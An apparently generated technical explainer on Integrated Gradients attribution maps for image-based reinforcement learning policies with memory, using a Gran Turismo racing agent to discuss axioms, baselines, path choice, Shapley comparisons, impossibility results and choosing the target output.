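# Integrated Gradients for visual policies with memory: what the maps show and how far to trust them

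## Policies that act on images and remember

Integrated Gradients divides one output of a neural network among its inputs. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced the method, which works on any network whose gradients can be computed, including nearly all networks in use. When a network drives a car or plays a video game from images, the method produces a map showing how much each pixel raised or lowered the network's score for the chosen action. If the network has a memory, the method can also assign values to earlier images.

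People want such pictures because they can't tell why a network made a decision by looking at its millions of parameters, and watching the car only shows where it went. Whether a picture is good evidence about the network depends on how someone made it and what they hoped to learn from it.

### A car steered from a small image

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent repeatedly receives an observation, chooses an action, and gets a reward, a number that scores the outcome. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) presents an agent trained this way to race against other cars in the PlayStation simulator Gran Turismo 7. The paper also includes Integrated Gradients maps of the agent, which makes it a good running example.

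The racing agent receives an image from the front of the car ten times a second, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. With three colour values per pixel, each image contains 12,288 numbers. The agent also receives the car's velocity, acceleration and rotation, the current state of the controls, and the steering angles of the last three steps. Its action is two numbers. One changes the steering angle by at most 3 degrees either way, and the other runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full throttle). The reward counts progress along the track and past other cars, minus penalties for cutting corners, touching barriers, hitting opponents and jerking the wheel.

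A policy is the function that turns what an agent observes into an action, and here it is a neural network. Its first layers reduce the image to 512 numbers, the next stage combines these with the sensor readings and a memory of earlier steps, and the last layers produce a bell curve of possible values for each command, steering and throttle. To explain the policy, we first have to choose a single number, called the target output, such as the centre of the steering curve.

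Training aims to maximize the return, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the r's are future rewards and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1 so that later rewards count for less. Lee and colleagues set γ to 0.9896. At ten steps a second, a reward's weight halves with about every 6.6 seconds of delay.

A value function, V, estimates the return from a given situation. Q estimates the return after a particular action in that situation, and Q minus V is the action's advantage, which is how much better it is than what the policy would do on average. In the racing agent, the actor network holds the policy, and a separate critic network estimates Q during training. The critic receives exact track geometry and the positions of nearby cars, which the actor never receives. A map of a value estimate therefore explains a different number from a map of a steering command, and in this agent the two numbers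 come from different networks.

### Why one image may not be enough

A single image of the car ahead doesn't show whether the gap is closing, because opponents' speeds "cannot be directly inferred from a single frame", as Lee and colleagues put it. Cars also hide one another, and a car that has drawn alongside is out of view. Vasco, Seno and colleagues, who built this agent's predecessor, note in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) that the camera may not show the apex or exit of a tight corner. When an observation leaves out something that a good action depends on, researchers call the condition partial observability.

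Memory matters more in some tasks than in others. The agent of Vasco and colleagues drove alone on the track and had no memory beyond its last few steering angles, yet on each of three tracks its lap times beat the fastest of more than 130,000 human players. The later agent raced 19 opponents, and when Lee and colleagues retrained it without its recurrent memory, it could not overtake a single car. The two set-ups also differ in other ways, but the contrast fits the idea that memory matters mainly for dealing with other cars.

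Designers usually give a policy information about the past in one of three forms. The simplest is stacked frames, where the policy receives the last few images combined into one input and has no access to older ones.

A recurrent state is a vector that the network carries from one time step to the next. At each step, the network computes a new state hₜ from the current observation xₜ and the previous state hₜ₋₁, so hₜ = f(xₜ, hₜ₋₁). The racing agent uses a gated recurrent unit, a standard recurrent layer, with a state of 512 numbers. There is no fixed limit on how far back the agent can remember, but everything it remembers has to fit in those 512 numbers, and training determines what the state keeps.

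A policy with a context window keeps a run of earlier images (or compressed versions of them) and processes them with the current one at every step. Transformers, the architecture behind most language models, work this way.

In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) built a set of small games for studying memory. They point out that stacks and fixed windows suffice only when the reward depends on a bounded stretch of the past. This is true of their version of Breakout, in which the ball disappears from view, but not of their MineSweeper, where the relevant stretch can grow as long as the game.

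All three kinds are temporal visual policies, meaning their actions depend on several images in sequence. In a stack or a window, the earlier images are inputs, so they can receive scores directly. A recurrent policy acts on one image, some sensor readings and a vector with no spatial layout, so tracing scores through that vector to the pixels of earlier images takes extra work.

### Gradients, blurs and Integrated Gradients

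If one input number, such as the red value of one pixel, increases slightly while the others stay fixed, the steering command changes a little. The change in the command divided by the change in the input is a slope. The gradient is the list of these slopes, one for each of the 12,288 input numbers. The software that trains networks can compute the whole list in a single backward pass.

An attribution map scores each input's contribution to the target output and arranges the scores in the shape of the image. Red usually marks inputs that raise the output, and blue marks inputs that lower it (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017, *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*).

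The quickest map to compute is the gradient itself, often as absolute values. *Dueling Network Architectures for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, de Freitas and Lanctot, 2015) introduced such maps to deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, by applying them to the driving game Enduro. The value map was bright on the road and the horizon, while the advantage map was bright only when a car was directly ahead.

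A gradient describes the network's behavior only at the current input. The racing agent's last layer uses a hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1. If a sharp bend pushes that layer's steering output to 0.995, the curve's slope there is 1 − 0.995², or about 0.01. This is a hundredth of its slope in the middle, so every pixel's gradient shrinks a hundredfold, including the gradients of the pixels that show the bend. At the last layer, this dims the whole map evenly. Inside the network, the same flattening affects some units but not others, which distorts the map's pattern. A feature can therefore change the output substantially and still score near zero, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, lists as a standing defect of gradient maps.

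An alternative is to cover one patch of the image at a time, rerun the network, and record how much the output changes. Each score then measures a change that actually happened. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, brought a version of this method to deep reinforcement learning. They blurred one small region of the current frame at a time and measured the change in the policy's outputs or in the value estimate. They used blur because a grey square adds edges and colour of its own.

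This method has drawbacks too. One map takes 256 extra runs of the network when frames are 80 by 80 pixels and patches are placed every 5 pixels. Patch size also affects the map. In one photograph that Ancona and colleagues tested, the map concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. Patching also produces images the game could never display, such as a road with one smudge in it. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, stress that such edits change pixels without changing the state of the game, so the network may have no sensible response to them.

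Integrated Gradients borrows from both approaches. It accumulates gradients at many points along a straight path from a baseline image (black or blurred, for example) to the real image. A near-zero gradient at the real image therefore doesn't erase the gradients from earlier on the path. The scores add up to the output for the real image minus the output for the baseline, a property called completeness. However, every score is relative to the chosen baseline, and the blended images along the path are no more natural than an image with a smudged road.

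### Sensitivity, dependence and need

People use maps to try to answer at least three different questions. They may want to know which small changes to the image would alter the steering most (sensitivity), how much the things in the image contributed to this steering command (dependence), or what the agent must see to race well (need).

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the difference between sensitivity and dependence with two investments, x₁ and x₂, that grow into a final capital of 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. The slopes are 1.05 and 10, so an extra dollar earns more in the second investment. But if someone put 100,000 dollars into the first and 1,000 into the second, 105,000 dollars of the final 115,000 came from the first and only 10,000 from the second. The two rankings are opposite but both correct, because the slopes measure sensitivity and the dollar amounts measure dependence. *The elephant in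 the interpretability room* (2020) makes the same distinction for language models between gradients, which measure sensitivity, and Integrated Gradients, which measures the effect of the actual input.

Whether a policy needs an input is a separate question, because the answer depends on the world as well as the network. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2025) gives an example. A self-driving car reaches a junction where a sign points right, although the routes to the left and right are equally long. Each move loses 1 point and arrival earns 10. Suppose the car follows the sign when it is visible and otherwise turns at random. The sign then raises the probability of a right turn from 0.5 to 1, so the car's behaviour depends on it, but the expected return is 8 with or without it. At the next junction a wrong turn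 ends the trip, so hiding the sign there cuts the expected return from 9 to 4.

Vasco and colleagues made gradient-based maps of their racing agent's steering, and the maps highlighted the car's rear-view mirror. They took this to mean that the policy used the view behind to locate itself on the track. They also report that the agent can still set superhuman lap times with no information from the mirror. The policy may well use the mirror without needing it to drive well.

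To find out what an agent needs, researchers often retrain it without one of its inputs. Vasco and colleagues found that agents trained without the image could not drive at all, and that agents trained without velocity readings drove more slowly. This is strong evidence about what agents of this design require, but weaker evidence about any one trained network, because a network trained without an input may learn to compensate for its absence.

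A map of the value function also doesn't show which parts of the image the policy needs to succeed, even though value is an estimate of success. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, consider a perfect tic-tac-toe player facing a perfect opponent. Every game ends in a draw, so the value estimate is zero in every position and every square gets a score of zero, including the squares with the two opposing marks that force the player to block. The scores correctly explain the estimate, which never varies, but they don't show that a player who couldn't see those marks would play differently and lose.

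An Integrated Gradients map of a steering command, then, bears on dependence. Readers often take it as an answer about need.

### Faithful maps and plausible maps

Even when a map addresses the right question, it can be wrong and still look convincing. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. For a map of pixels, faithfulness means how well the scores match what the output depends on. On that account, a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because nobody has a reason to doubt it.

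A faithful map can look absurd. Greydanus and colleagues added a few "hint pixels" to the top of the screen in three Atari games to encode a strong player's next move, and trained networks to copy that player. Control networks got random hint pixels instead. Both groups played at or above human level, and the researchers could tell them apart only from the maps, where the hint pixels stood out for the first group. Someone who knew only that the agent played Breakout well might have expected the map to highlight the ball and paddle, and rejected it as broken.

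Trusting a map because it looks sensible is the opposite mistake, and an easier one to make. Ancona and colleagues compared two maps of a handwritten zero. Integrated Gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and blanking out single pixels did not. The Integrated Gradients map looks more sensible, because a person would also cite the hole as evidence for a zero. The researchers then deleted pixels in the order each map ranked them. Deleting by the single-pixel ranking changed the output more at first, and the Integrated Gradients ranking had the larger effect only after about 20 deletions. They take this to mean that blanking single pixels captures what each pixel does alone, while Integrated Gradients is better at capturing what many do together. That difference is a reason to prefer one map or the other for a given purpose, regardless of which looks more sensible.

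It is especially tempting to trust a plausible map when the task is driving, because most viewers already have opinions about where a driver should look. A map that is bright on the car ahead and the edge of the road will seem right even if the steering command depended on neither.

Checking an explanation is hard because, although every weight in the network can be inspected, nobody can simply read off what a particular steering command was based on. Researchers therefore rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis on explaining language models, notes that these tests may capture different aspects of faithfulness and that their conclusions can vary across tasks and models. It describes validating faithfulness as a problem that is still open.

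## How Integrated Gradients divides an output among its inputs

The formula for Integrated Gradients needs three symbols: x for the real input, x′ for the baseline, and F for the function that turns an input into the target output. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* defines the score of input number i as

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

α is a position on the straight line from the baseline to the real input. If the baseline is black, α = 0.3 gives the real frame at 30% of its brightness. The term ∂F/∂xᵢ is the slope of the output with respect to input i at that position, and integrating it over α from 0 to 1 gives the average slope along the line. The factor in front is the difference between input i's real value and its baseline value. Each score is this difference times the average slope, so it has the same units as the target output. For a steering command,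 a pixel's score is an amount of steering.

Because of the distance factor, an input with the same value in the baseline and the frame scores zero, however steeply the output depends on it. This is one reason the choice of baseline matters. Implementations approximate the integral with an average over usually 20 to 300 positions, which adds some numerical error.

### A gradient that vanishes

The standard example of why Integrated Gradients uses an integral is the one-input function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). A ReLU (rectified linear unit) is a common building block of neural networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function therefore equals x below x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on.

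At x = 2 the function is flat, so the gradient is 0, and a gradient map gives the only input a score of 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input still gives 0. Yet the output is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2, and only x could have caused the change.

With a baseline of 0, Integrated Gradients averages the slope over all points between 0 and 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of that interval and 0 over the second, so the average is 1/2. Multiplying this by the distance from the baseline gives a score of 2 × 1/2 = 1, which equals the whole change in the output.

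When the racing agent's steering output has levelled off in a sharp bend, its gradient at the actual frame is close to zero. Integrated Gradients can similarly pick up nonzero gradients from dimmer versions of the frame, where the steering output still changes with brightness.

### Why the scores add up

Completeness follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus. Let g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) be the output as we slide along the line, so that g(0) is the output for the baseline and g(1) the output for the real input. By the chain rule,

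g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0). Integrating the right side term by term gives the Integrated Gradients scores, one per input. Therefore

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

If the steering output is −0.1 for the baseline and 0.7 for the frame, the scores sum to 0.8. The derivation also works when we vary only the image, from its baseline to the real frame, and hold the sensor readings and the memory at their real values. The pixel scores then sum to the change in output that the image alone produces.

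Completeness fixes the sum of the scores, but how that sum is divided depends on the path from the baseline to the input. Take F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). Along the straight line, the slope of F in each variable averages 1/2, so x₁ and x₂ each score 1/2. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (Lerma and Lucas, 2021) considers other paths. If we plot the path in the unit square, with x₁ on the horizontal axis and x₂ on the vertical, x₁'s score is the area under the curve and x₂'s is the area above it, so the two always sum to 1. If we raise x₁ from 0 to 1 before raising x₂, the area under the curve is 0, so x₁ scores 0 and x₂ scores 1.

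A path method is any method that integrates gradients along a chosen route. All path methods satisfy completeness, so a close match between the sum of the scores and the change in the output is a check on the arithmetic but no evidence that the straight line was the right route.

The derivation assumes that slopes exist, but ReLUs put kinks in the function. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* required only that F be continuous, with slopes at almost every input. Lerma and Lucas point out that this isn't enough, because Cantor's staircase is continuous and has slope zero almost everywhere, yet it climbs from 0 to 1. They proved completeness under two stronger conditions. The output may never change by more than a fixed multiple of the change in the input, and slopes must exist at almost every point on the line from the baseline to the input. Networks built from common layers generally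 meet the first condition over a bounded range of inputs, but the second can fail. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has a kink at every point on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so the scores are undefined. Software still returns numbers, which depend on how it breaks ties.

### The axioms

"Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks" justifies Integrated Gradients by axioms, properties that any attribution method ought to have. It abandons justification by experiment because no test it considered could separate the effects of a bad attribution method, a badly behaved network, and feeding the network altered images. Completeness is one of the axioms, and the other main ones follow.

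- Sensitivity. If the input and the baseline differ in one number only, and the outputs differ, that number gets a nonzero score. A companion axiom, often called dummy, gives zero to any input that the function ignores.
- Implementation invariance. Two networks that compute the same function get the same scores, however differently their layers are arranged.
- Linearity. If F = aF₁ + bF₂, the scores for F are a times the scores for F₁ plus b times the scores for F₂.
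- Symmetry. If swapping two inputs never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal scores.

The plain gradient satisfies implementation invariance because it depends only on the function the network computes. It fails sensitivity, as the flat stretch at x = 2 showed. DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation satisfy sensitivity but fail implementation invariance. They replace gradients with finite differences and pass these backwards through the network layer by layer. The chain rule doesn't hold for finite differences, so two networks that compute the same function can get different attributions.

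Integrated Gradients satisfies every property on the list. Sensitivity, for example, follows from completeness and the distance factor. If only one input differs from the baseline, the distance factor makes every other input's score zero, so by completeness that one input's score must equal the entire change in the output.

### Sharing a bill

The formula is older than its use on neural networks. In 1974 the game theorists Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published a theory that yields a rule for sharing costs. For example, if several towns share a water system, F(x) could be the cost of meeting their demands x. Each town pays its demand times the average extra cost of supplying it one more unit, where the average is taken as all demands grow in proportion from zero to x. This is the Integrated Gradients formula with a baseline of zero.

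Shapley had proposed a different rule in 1953, for games with a finite number of players. To apply it to a network, switch the inputs one at a time from their baseline values to their real ones and credit each input with the jump in the output when its turn comes. Then average over all possible orders. If v(S) is the output when the inputs in the set S have their real values and the rest have baseline values, the Shapley value of input i among n inputs is

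φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out i, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley. Other versions represent a missing input in other ways, for instance by averaging over training data, and can give very different scores for the same prediction.

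Integrated Gradients and the Shapley rule can divide the same output differently. Let F = min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). On the straight line between them the inputs are (α, 3α), so x₁ is always the smaller. The slope of F is therefore 1 for x₁ and 0 for x₂, and Integrated Gradients gives the full output of 1 to x₁ and nothing to x₂. Under the Shapley rule, whichever input is switched on first adds nothing, because the other is still zero, and switching on the second raises the output to 1. Each input comes second in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

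Suppose a throttle command equals the smaller of two internal readings, one for how straight the road is (1) and one for how clear it is (3). Integrated Gradients attributes the whole command to straightness, the reading that limited it. But if we blanked out the clear road and its reading fell to zero, the throttle would fall to zero too. A reader who took the map to show everything the command relied on would miss its dependence on the road being clear. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* includes a min-function example like this one and calls the preference for crediting one reading or both "somewhat subjective".

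In other cases the Shapley answer looks worse. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives the example F = u¹⁰⁰v, where u and v are the distances of two inputs from their baseline values and both equal 2. The Shapley rule splits the output evenly, while Integrated Gradients gives 100/101 of it to u and 1/101 to v, in proportion to their exponents.

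Sundararajan and Najmi trace the disagreement to two further properties. Integrated Gradients satisfies proportionality, which means the scores are proportional to the input values when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero. Baseline Shapley instead satisfies demand monotonicity, which means that if the output never falls when an input rises, raising that input never lowers its score.

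The min function illustrates Integrated Gradients' lack of demand monotonicity. When x₂ is 3 and x₁ rises from 2.9 to 3.1, the score for x₁ falls from 2.9 to 0 and the score for x₂ rises from 0 to 3, although the output rises only from 2.9 to 3. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) proved more generally, in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, that in networks with ReLU or max units, a small change in the input can cause a disproportionately large change in the scores. So in a sequence of maps from a moving car, a bright patch that jumps from one object to another between frames need not mean that the policy has changed its behaviour.

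For images, the choice between the two methods usually depends on how much computation each needs. Evaluating a single order of the racing agent's 12,288 pixel values takes 12,288 runs of the network, and there are 12,288 factorial possible orders. Those runs also use images that combine real and baseline pixels, which may look unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Is the straight line the only choice?

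The 2017 paper also argued that Integrated Gradients is the only method that follows from the axioms. The argument had two steps, and both turned out to have gaps. The first was that only path methods satisfy completeness, linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. The second was that Integrated Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry, with a known exception for averages over several paths, including the Shapley rule.

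The first rests on Eric Friedman's 2004 theorem about cost sharing. Lundstrom and colleagues noticed that the theorem's assumptions about costs don't hold for networks. When people share the cost of water, asking for more never lowers the total bill, and nobody's share is negative. But a network's output can rise or fall as a pixel brightens, so its scores must be allowed to be positive or negative. Once negative scores are allowed, the theorem no longer rules out some unusual paths.

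The function F = x₁x₂ again gives an example. One path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) goes right, up, left and down around the whole square, then right and up again. On this path x₁ scores −1 and x₂ scores 2, even though the product never falls when either input rises. The scores still sum to 1, and the method still satisfies linearity, dummy and implementation invariance. Neither a path that moves each input in only one direction nor an average of such paths could give x₁ a negative score here. Friedman's theorem covers only methods that use such paths or averages of them, so the 2017 claim is false as stated.

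Lundstrom and colleagues fixed this by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. It requires that no input get a negative score if moving any input from its baseline value towards its real value never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this axiom as well as completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over one-directional paths. The result extends to common networks with kinks wherever the scores exist. Integrated Gradients uses a single such path, while the Shapley rule averages over n! of them, where n is the number of inputs.

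The second step has a gap because the symmetry axiom applies only when two inputs have equal actual values and equal baseline values. Lerma and Lucas built a family of paths that are straight in those cases and bend in all others, and these paths also satisfy the axiom. Their counterexample shows that symmetry does not require a straight path, though they call the example artificial and see no reason to give up the straight line because of it.

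Lundstrom and Razaviyayn then gave four sets of conditions that do single out Integrated Gradients. Two of them use affine scale invariance, which means that an input's units don't affect its score. For instance, a pixel gets the same score whether pixel values run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 255.

| What the proof assumes about the method | What then singles out Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|
| It integrates along a single path that moves each input in one direction only | Symmetry and affine scale invariance |
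| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance | Proportionality |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy (and, for networks with kinks, non-decreasing positivity) | If one output is everywhere at least as steep in one input as a second output is in another input, its score per unit of distance is at least as large |
| Scores for a smooth function are the limit of the scores for its polynomial approximations | A product of powers divides its value in proportion to the powers |

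The proofs are sound, but each depends on an assumption that a sceptic could reject. The first assumes a single path, which rules out the Shapley rule. Proportionality makes sense for investors who all put dollars into one fund, but Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that it looks less natural for the inputs of a network. The last condition comes close to assuming the answer, since it prescribes how to divide the building blocks from which every smooth function of this kind is made. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best, and suggest choosing one according to which of these conditions suits the application.

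More recently, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) proved in *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* that once a path is fixed, a short list of axioms leaves only one way to divide the output along it, which is to integrate each input's slope times its movement. Where the path starts and how it runs remain open. They propose choosing the path with a generative model that turns random noise into realistic images by the most efficient flow. In the ideal case, each image's path is again a straight line, but its baseline depends on the image. They don't present this as the one correct path either.

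### What the axioms buy

The axioms themselves may not guarantee what a reader wants from a map. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) argue in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that they are too restrictive. If a function depends on only one input, completeness and dummy require that input's score to be the function's output at the input's actual value minus its output at the baseline. With linearity added, the scores for any smooth function equal the plain gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that shrinks as the function gets closer to linear. Taimeskhanov and Garreau worry that known faults of gradient maps, such as a tendency to highlight edges whatever the network does, may carry over to every method that satisfies the axioms.

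That worry is fair for nearly linear networks. It is weaker for other networks, because the upper bound on the remainder grows with the number of inputs and the curvature of the function. For a strongly curved network with 12,288 pixel values, the bound allows a very large remainder. In the flat-stretch example, the gradient was zero, so the entire score came from the remainder.

Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) proved a more damaging result in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Suppose an engineer sees a positive score on a patch of kerb and wants to know whether a slightly brighter kerb would steer the car further right. The engineer needs a rule for turning scores into an answer, such as "yes if the score is positive". If the scores come from a complete and linear method, then for moderately rich classes of models, including neural networks, no such rule can do better in the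 worst case than a coin toss, which gives yes equally often whether the true answer is yes or no. The theorem applies to both Integrated Gradients and the widely used Shapley-based method SHAP.

An example with one input shows how this can happen. Let the baseline be 0 and the real value 1. Network A outputs x. Network B's output rises with slope 2 until it reaches 1.5 at x = 0.75, then falls with slope −2, passing through 1 at x = 1. Both outputs go from 0 to 1 between the baseline and the real input, so completeness requires the same score of 1 for both networks, even though increasing x slightly above 1 raises A's output and lowers B's.

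Linearity extends the argument to networks with many inputs. Suppose we add to any network a term g that depends on only one pixel, equals zero near that pixel's real value, and equals some number c at its baseline value. The network's output stays the same near the real image. But the added term's score is 0 − c, so the pixel's total score drops by c. Since c can be any number, the same local behaviour is compatible with every possible score for that pixel. This construction requires a class of networks rich enough to contain such additions and a baseline outside the neighbourhood in question. A deep network and a black baseline will normally satisfy both requirements.

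An engineer could reasonably object that the theorem describes a worst case, since nobody trains a racing policy with a deliberately adversarial extra term. Experiments have to settle how much the theorem matters in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues note that researchers have seen many cases in which methods with plausible explanations failed in practice. Completeness and linearity therefore can't justify trusting a map on local questions, though some maps may still be useful for them.

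Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what people can infer from its scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* therefore isn't quite right to summarise the theorem as showing that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. That summary better fits a result in *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) about ranking strongly correlated inputs, such as neighbouring pixels. If two equally accurate networks rely on such inputs in opposite orders, a ranking that orders every pair can't be faithful to both networks and also stay the same between them. The proof takes four lines, and a computer has checked it. If someone trained the racing agent twice, the bright band on a map could move from one side of a white line to the other without either map being wrong.

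### Narrower questions

The impossibility theorem applies only to inferring local behaviour from scores measured against a distant baseline. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. Wherever the gradient exists and isn't zero, its sign correctly shows whether a small enough change in the kerb's brightness will raise or lower the output. The gradient satisfies fewer axioms than Integrated Gradients, but it is better suited to this question because it measures the local effect directly. Integrated Gradients instead divides up the change in output between the baseline and the frame.

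A counterfactual explanation describes a changed input that would have led to a different decision. Albini, Sharma and colleagues (2023) proved in *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* that Shapley-type attributions and counterfactual explanations are equivalent under certain conditions, after adjustments to both. Moving from one to the other is justified only after checking those conditions.

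Even accurate scores can mislead when it is unclear what the map is supposed to show. Suppose one patch of the image records a brake light plus haze, a second patch records only the haze, and the network subtracts the second from the first to recover the brake light. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives the haze patch a negative score, although that patch alone carries no information about whether the car ahead is braking. Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Integrated Gradients, Shapley values and many other methods as giving importance to suppressors, and treats this as a failing. That is right if the map is supposed to show where the information about braking is, but if it is supposed to show what the network's output depends on, the score is correct, because the network does use the haze patch.

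Bilodeau and colleagues show that once the question is concrete, evaluating the network many times can beat far more elaborate attribution methods. For example, the engineer can brighten the kerb in twenty small steps, run the policy on each image and record the steering command. This takes fewer runs than many Integrated Gradients maps need, and it shows directly how the command responds at those twenty brightness levels. However, it covers only the patch and the kind of change that the engineer thought to try. A frame contains many patches, so a map can still help the engineer decide which to test first.

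## Choosing the output, the baseline and the number of steps

Two engineers can run Integrated Gradients on the same policy and frame and get very different maps. One may have explained the steering command and the other its log-probability. They may have used different baselines, averaged the gradients over different numbers of steps, or coloured the scores differently.

### Which number to explain

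For a policy that steers, the obvious output to explain is the steering command. A positive score then means that a pixel pushed the command toward one particular side. Many policies, like the racing agent, compute the command by applying a hyperbolic tangent (tanh) to a number u. We could equally explain u, which may give a quite different map.

Suppose a kerb and a braking board each add 2 to u, and the baseline is black. As the frame brightens along the path, the network responds fully to the kerb by half brightness and only then starts to respond to the board. A map of u gives each of them 2, but a map of the command gives the kerb tanh(2) = 0.964 and the board tanh(4) − tanh(2) = 0.035, because the tanh curve has nearly levelled off before the board has any effect. The kerb scores 27 times as much as the board because the network responds to it at a lower brightness. If both responses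 grew in proportion to brightness, the tanh would only rescale the map. The command is the natural target in gentle bends because it is what moves the car, but u is often more informative near full lock.

Another candidate is the log-probability of the action the car took. For a bell curve with centre μ and width σ, the log-density of an action a is −(a − μ)²/(2σ²) − log σ, plus a constant. If a = 0.7 and the centre moves from −0.1 at the baseline to 0.7 at the frame while σ stays at 0.2, the scores sum to 0.8²/(2 × 0.2²) = 8, whereas a map of the command would sum to 0.8. A positive score means "towards the action taken", whether that was left or right. A pixel that only makes the policy more certain, by shrinking σ, also gets a score, although it doesn't change the steering command.

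A game-playing agent usually picks from a list of actions. Its network computes one number per action, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

p_a = e^(z_a) / Σ_b e^(z_b)

Adding the same amount t to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, even when t depends on the image, because e^t cancels in the softmax. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, modified a standard image classifier this way, adding to every logit ten times the summed activity in the top left corner of a late layer. The probabilities stayed the same for every image, but the logit maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients at a late layer, now highlighted the top left corner for both the soccer ball and maze classes. Integrated Gradients has the same weakness because it is linear, so adding t to a logit adds the entire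 map of t to that logit's map.

Probabilities don't have this problem. The slope of p_a is p_a Σ_b p_b (slope of z_a − slope of z_b), so anything that all the logits share cancels in each difference. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves the same identity for whole Grad-CAM maps. However, probabilities saturate, since every term is small when p_a is close to 0 or 1. Taking the logarithm removes the leading p_a, which gives more weight to the part of the path where the action is still unlikely. This rarely made a visible difference in the preliminary tests of *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), which were mainly on Grad-CAM and a version of it that integrates gradients.

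The difference z_brake − z_accelerate is a better target than either logit alone for explaining why the agent braked rather than accelerated. Contributions common to both logits cancel, softmax saturation doesn't shrink the gradients, and a positive score means that a pixel raised the brake logit relative to the accelerate logit.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared raw and softmaxed outputs on agents that play Pac-Man, Space Invaders and Breakout. For each object on screen, they recorded the action its attribution scores favoured most. They then took a majority vote among the objects near the agent and counted how often the winning action matched the agent's real one. Maps of the softmaxed outputs did better throughout.

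The algebra of t also explains why a value map doesn't explain an action. An agent that acts on Q-values picks the action with the largest Q, and each Q is V plus the action's advantage A. V is the same for every action, so, like t, it can raise or lower all the Q-values without changing the choice. By linearity, the map of Q is the map of V plus the map of A, and V is often far larger than A. *Benchmarking Perturbation-Based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2022) reports Q-values of around 1 in some Pac-Man states and around 50 in others. Suppose moving left is worth 50.2 and moving right 50.0, and both are worth 0 at the baseline. If we take V as the average of the two, 50.1 of the 50.2 units in the map for "left" come from V, and only 0.1 comes from the advantage of moving left.

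For this reason, Huber and colleagues tested maps separately against the Q-value and against the advantage, which they estimated as Q minus its average over all actions. The two tests favoured different methods, though none of the five methods tested was Integrated Gradients. With black pixels as filler, covering patches worked very well for the Q-value in most games, while SARFA, which isolates the chosen action, worked best for the advantage. A map of V shows what makes the agent's prospects good or bad, so a distant rival could dominate it without influencing the steering.

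### Holding the speed fixed

A racing policy with speed sensors has inputs that don't appear in the picture. Suppose the braking command is b × v, where b is a bend reading from the image and v is the speed. Both range from 0 to 1, and both are currently 1. If we raise b from 0 to 1 by varying only the image and keep v at 1, the pixels get the whole command, 1. If we start both from 0, the straight-line path attributes 1/2 to the pixels and 1/2 to the speed.

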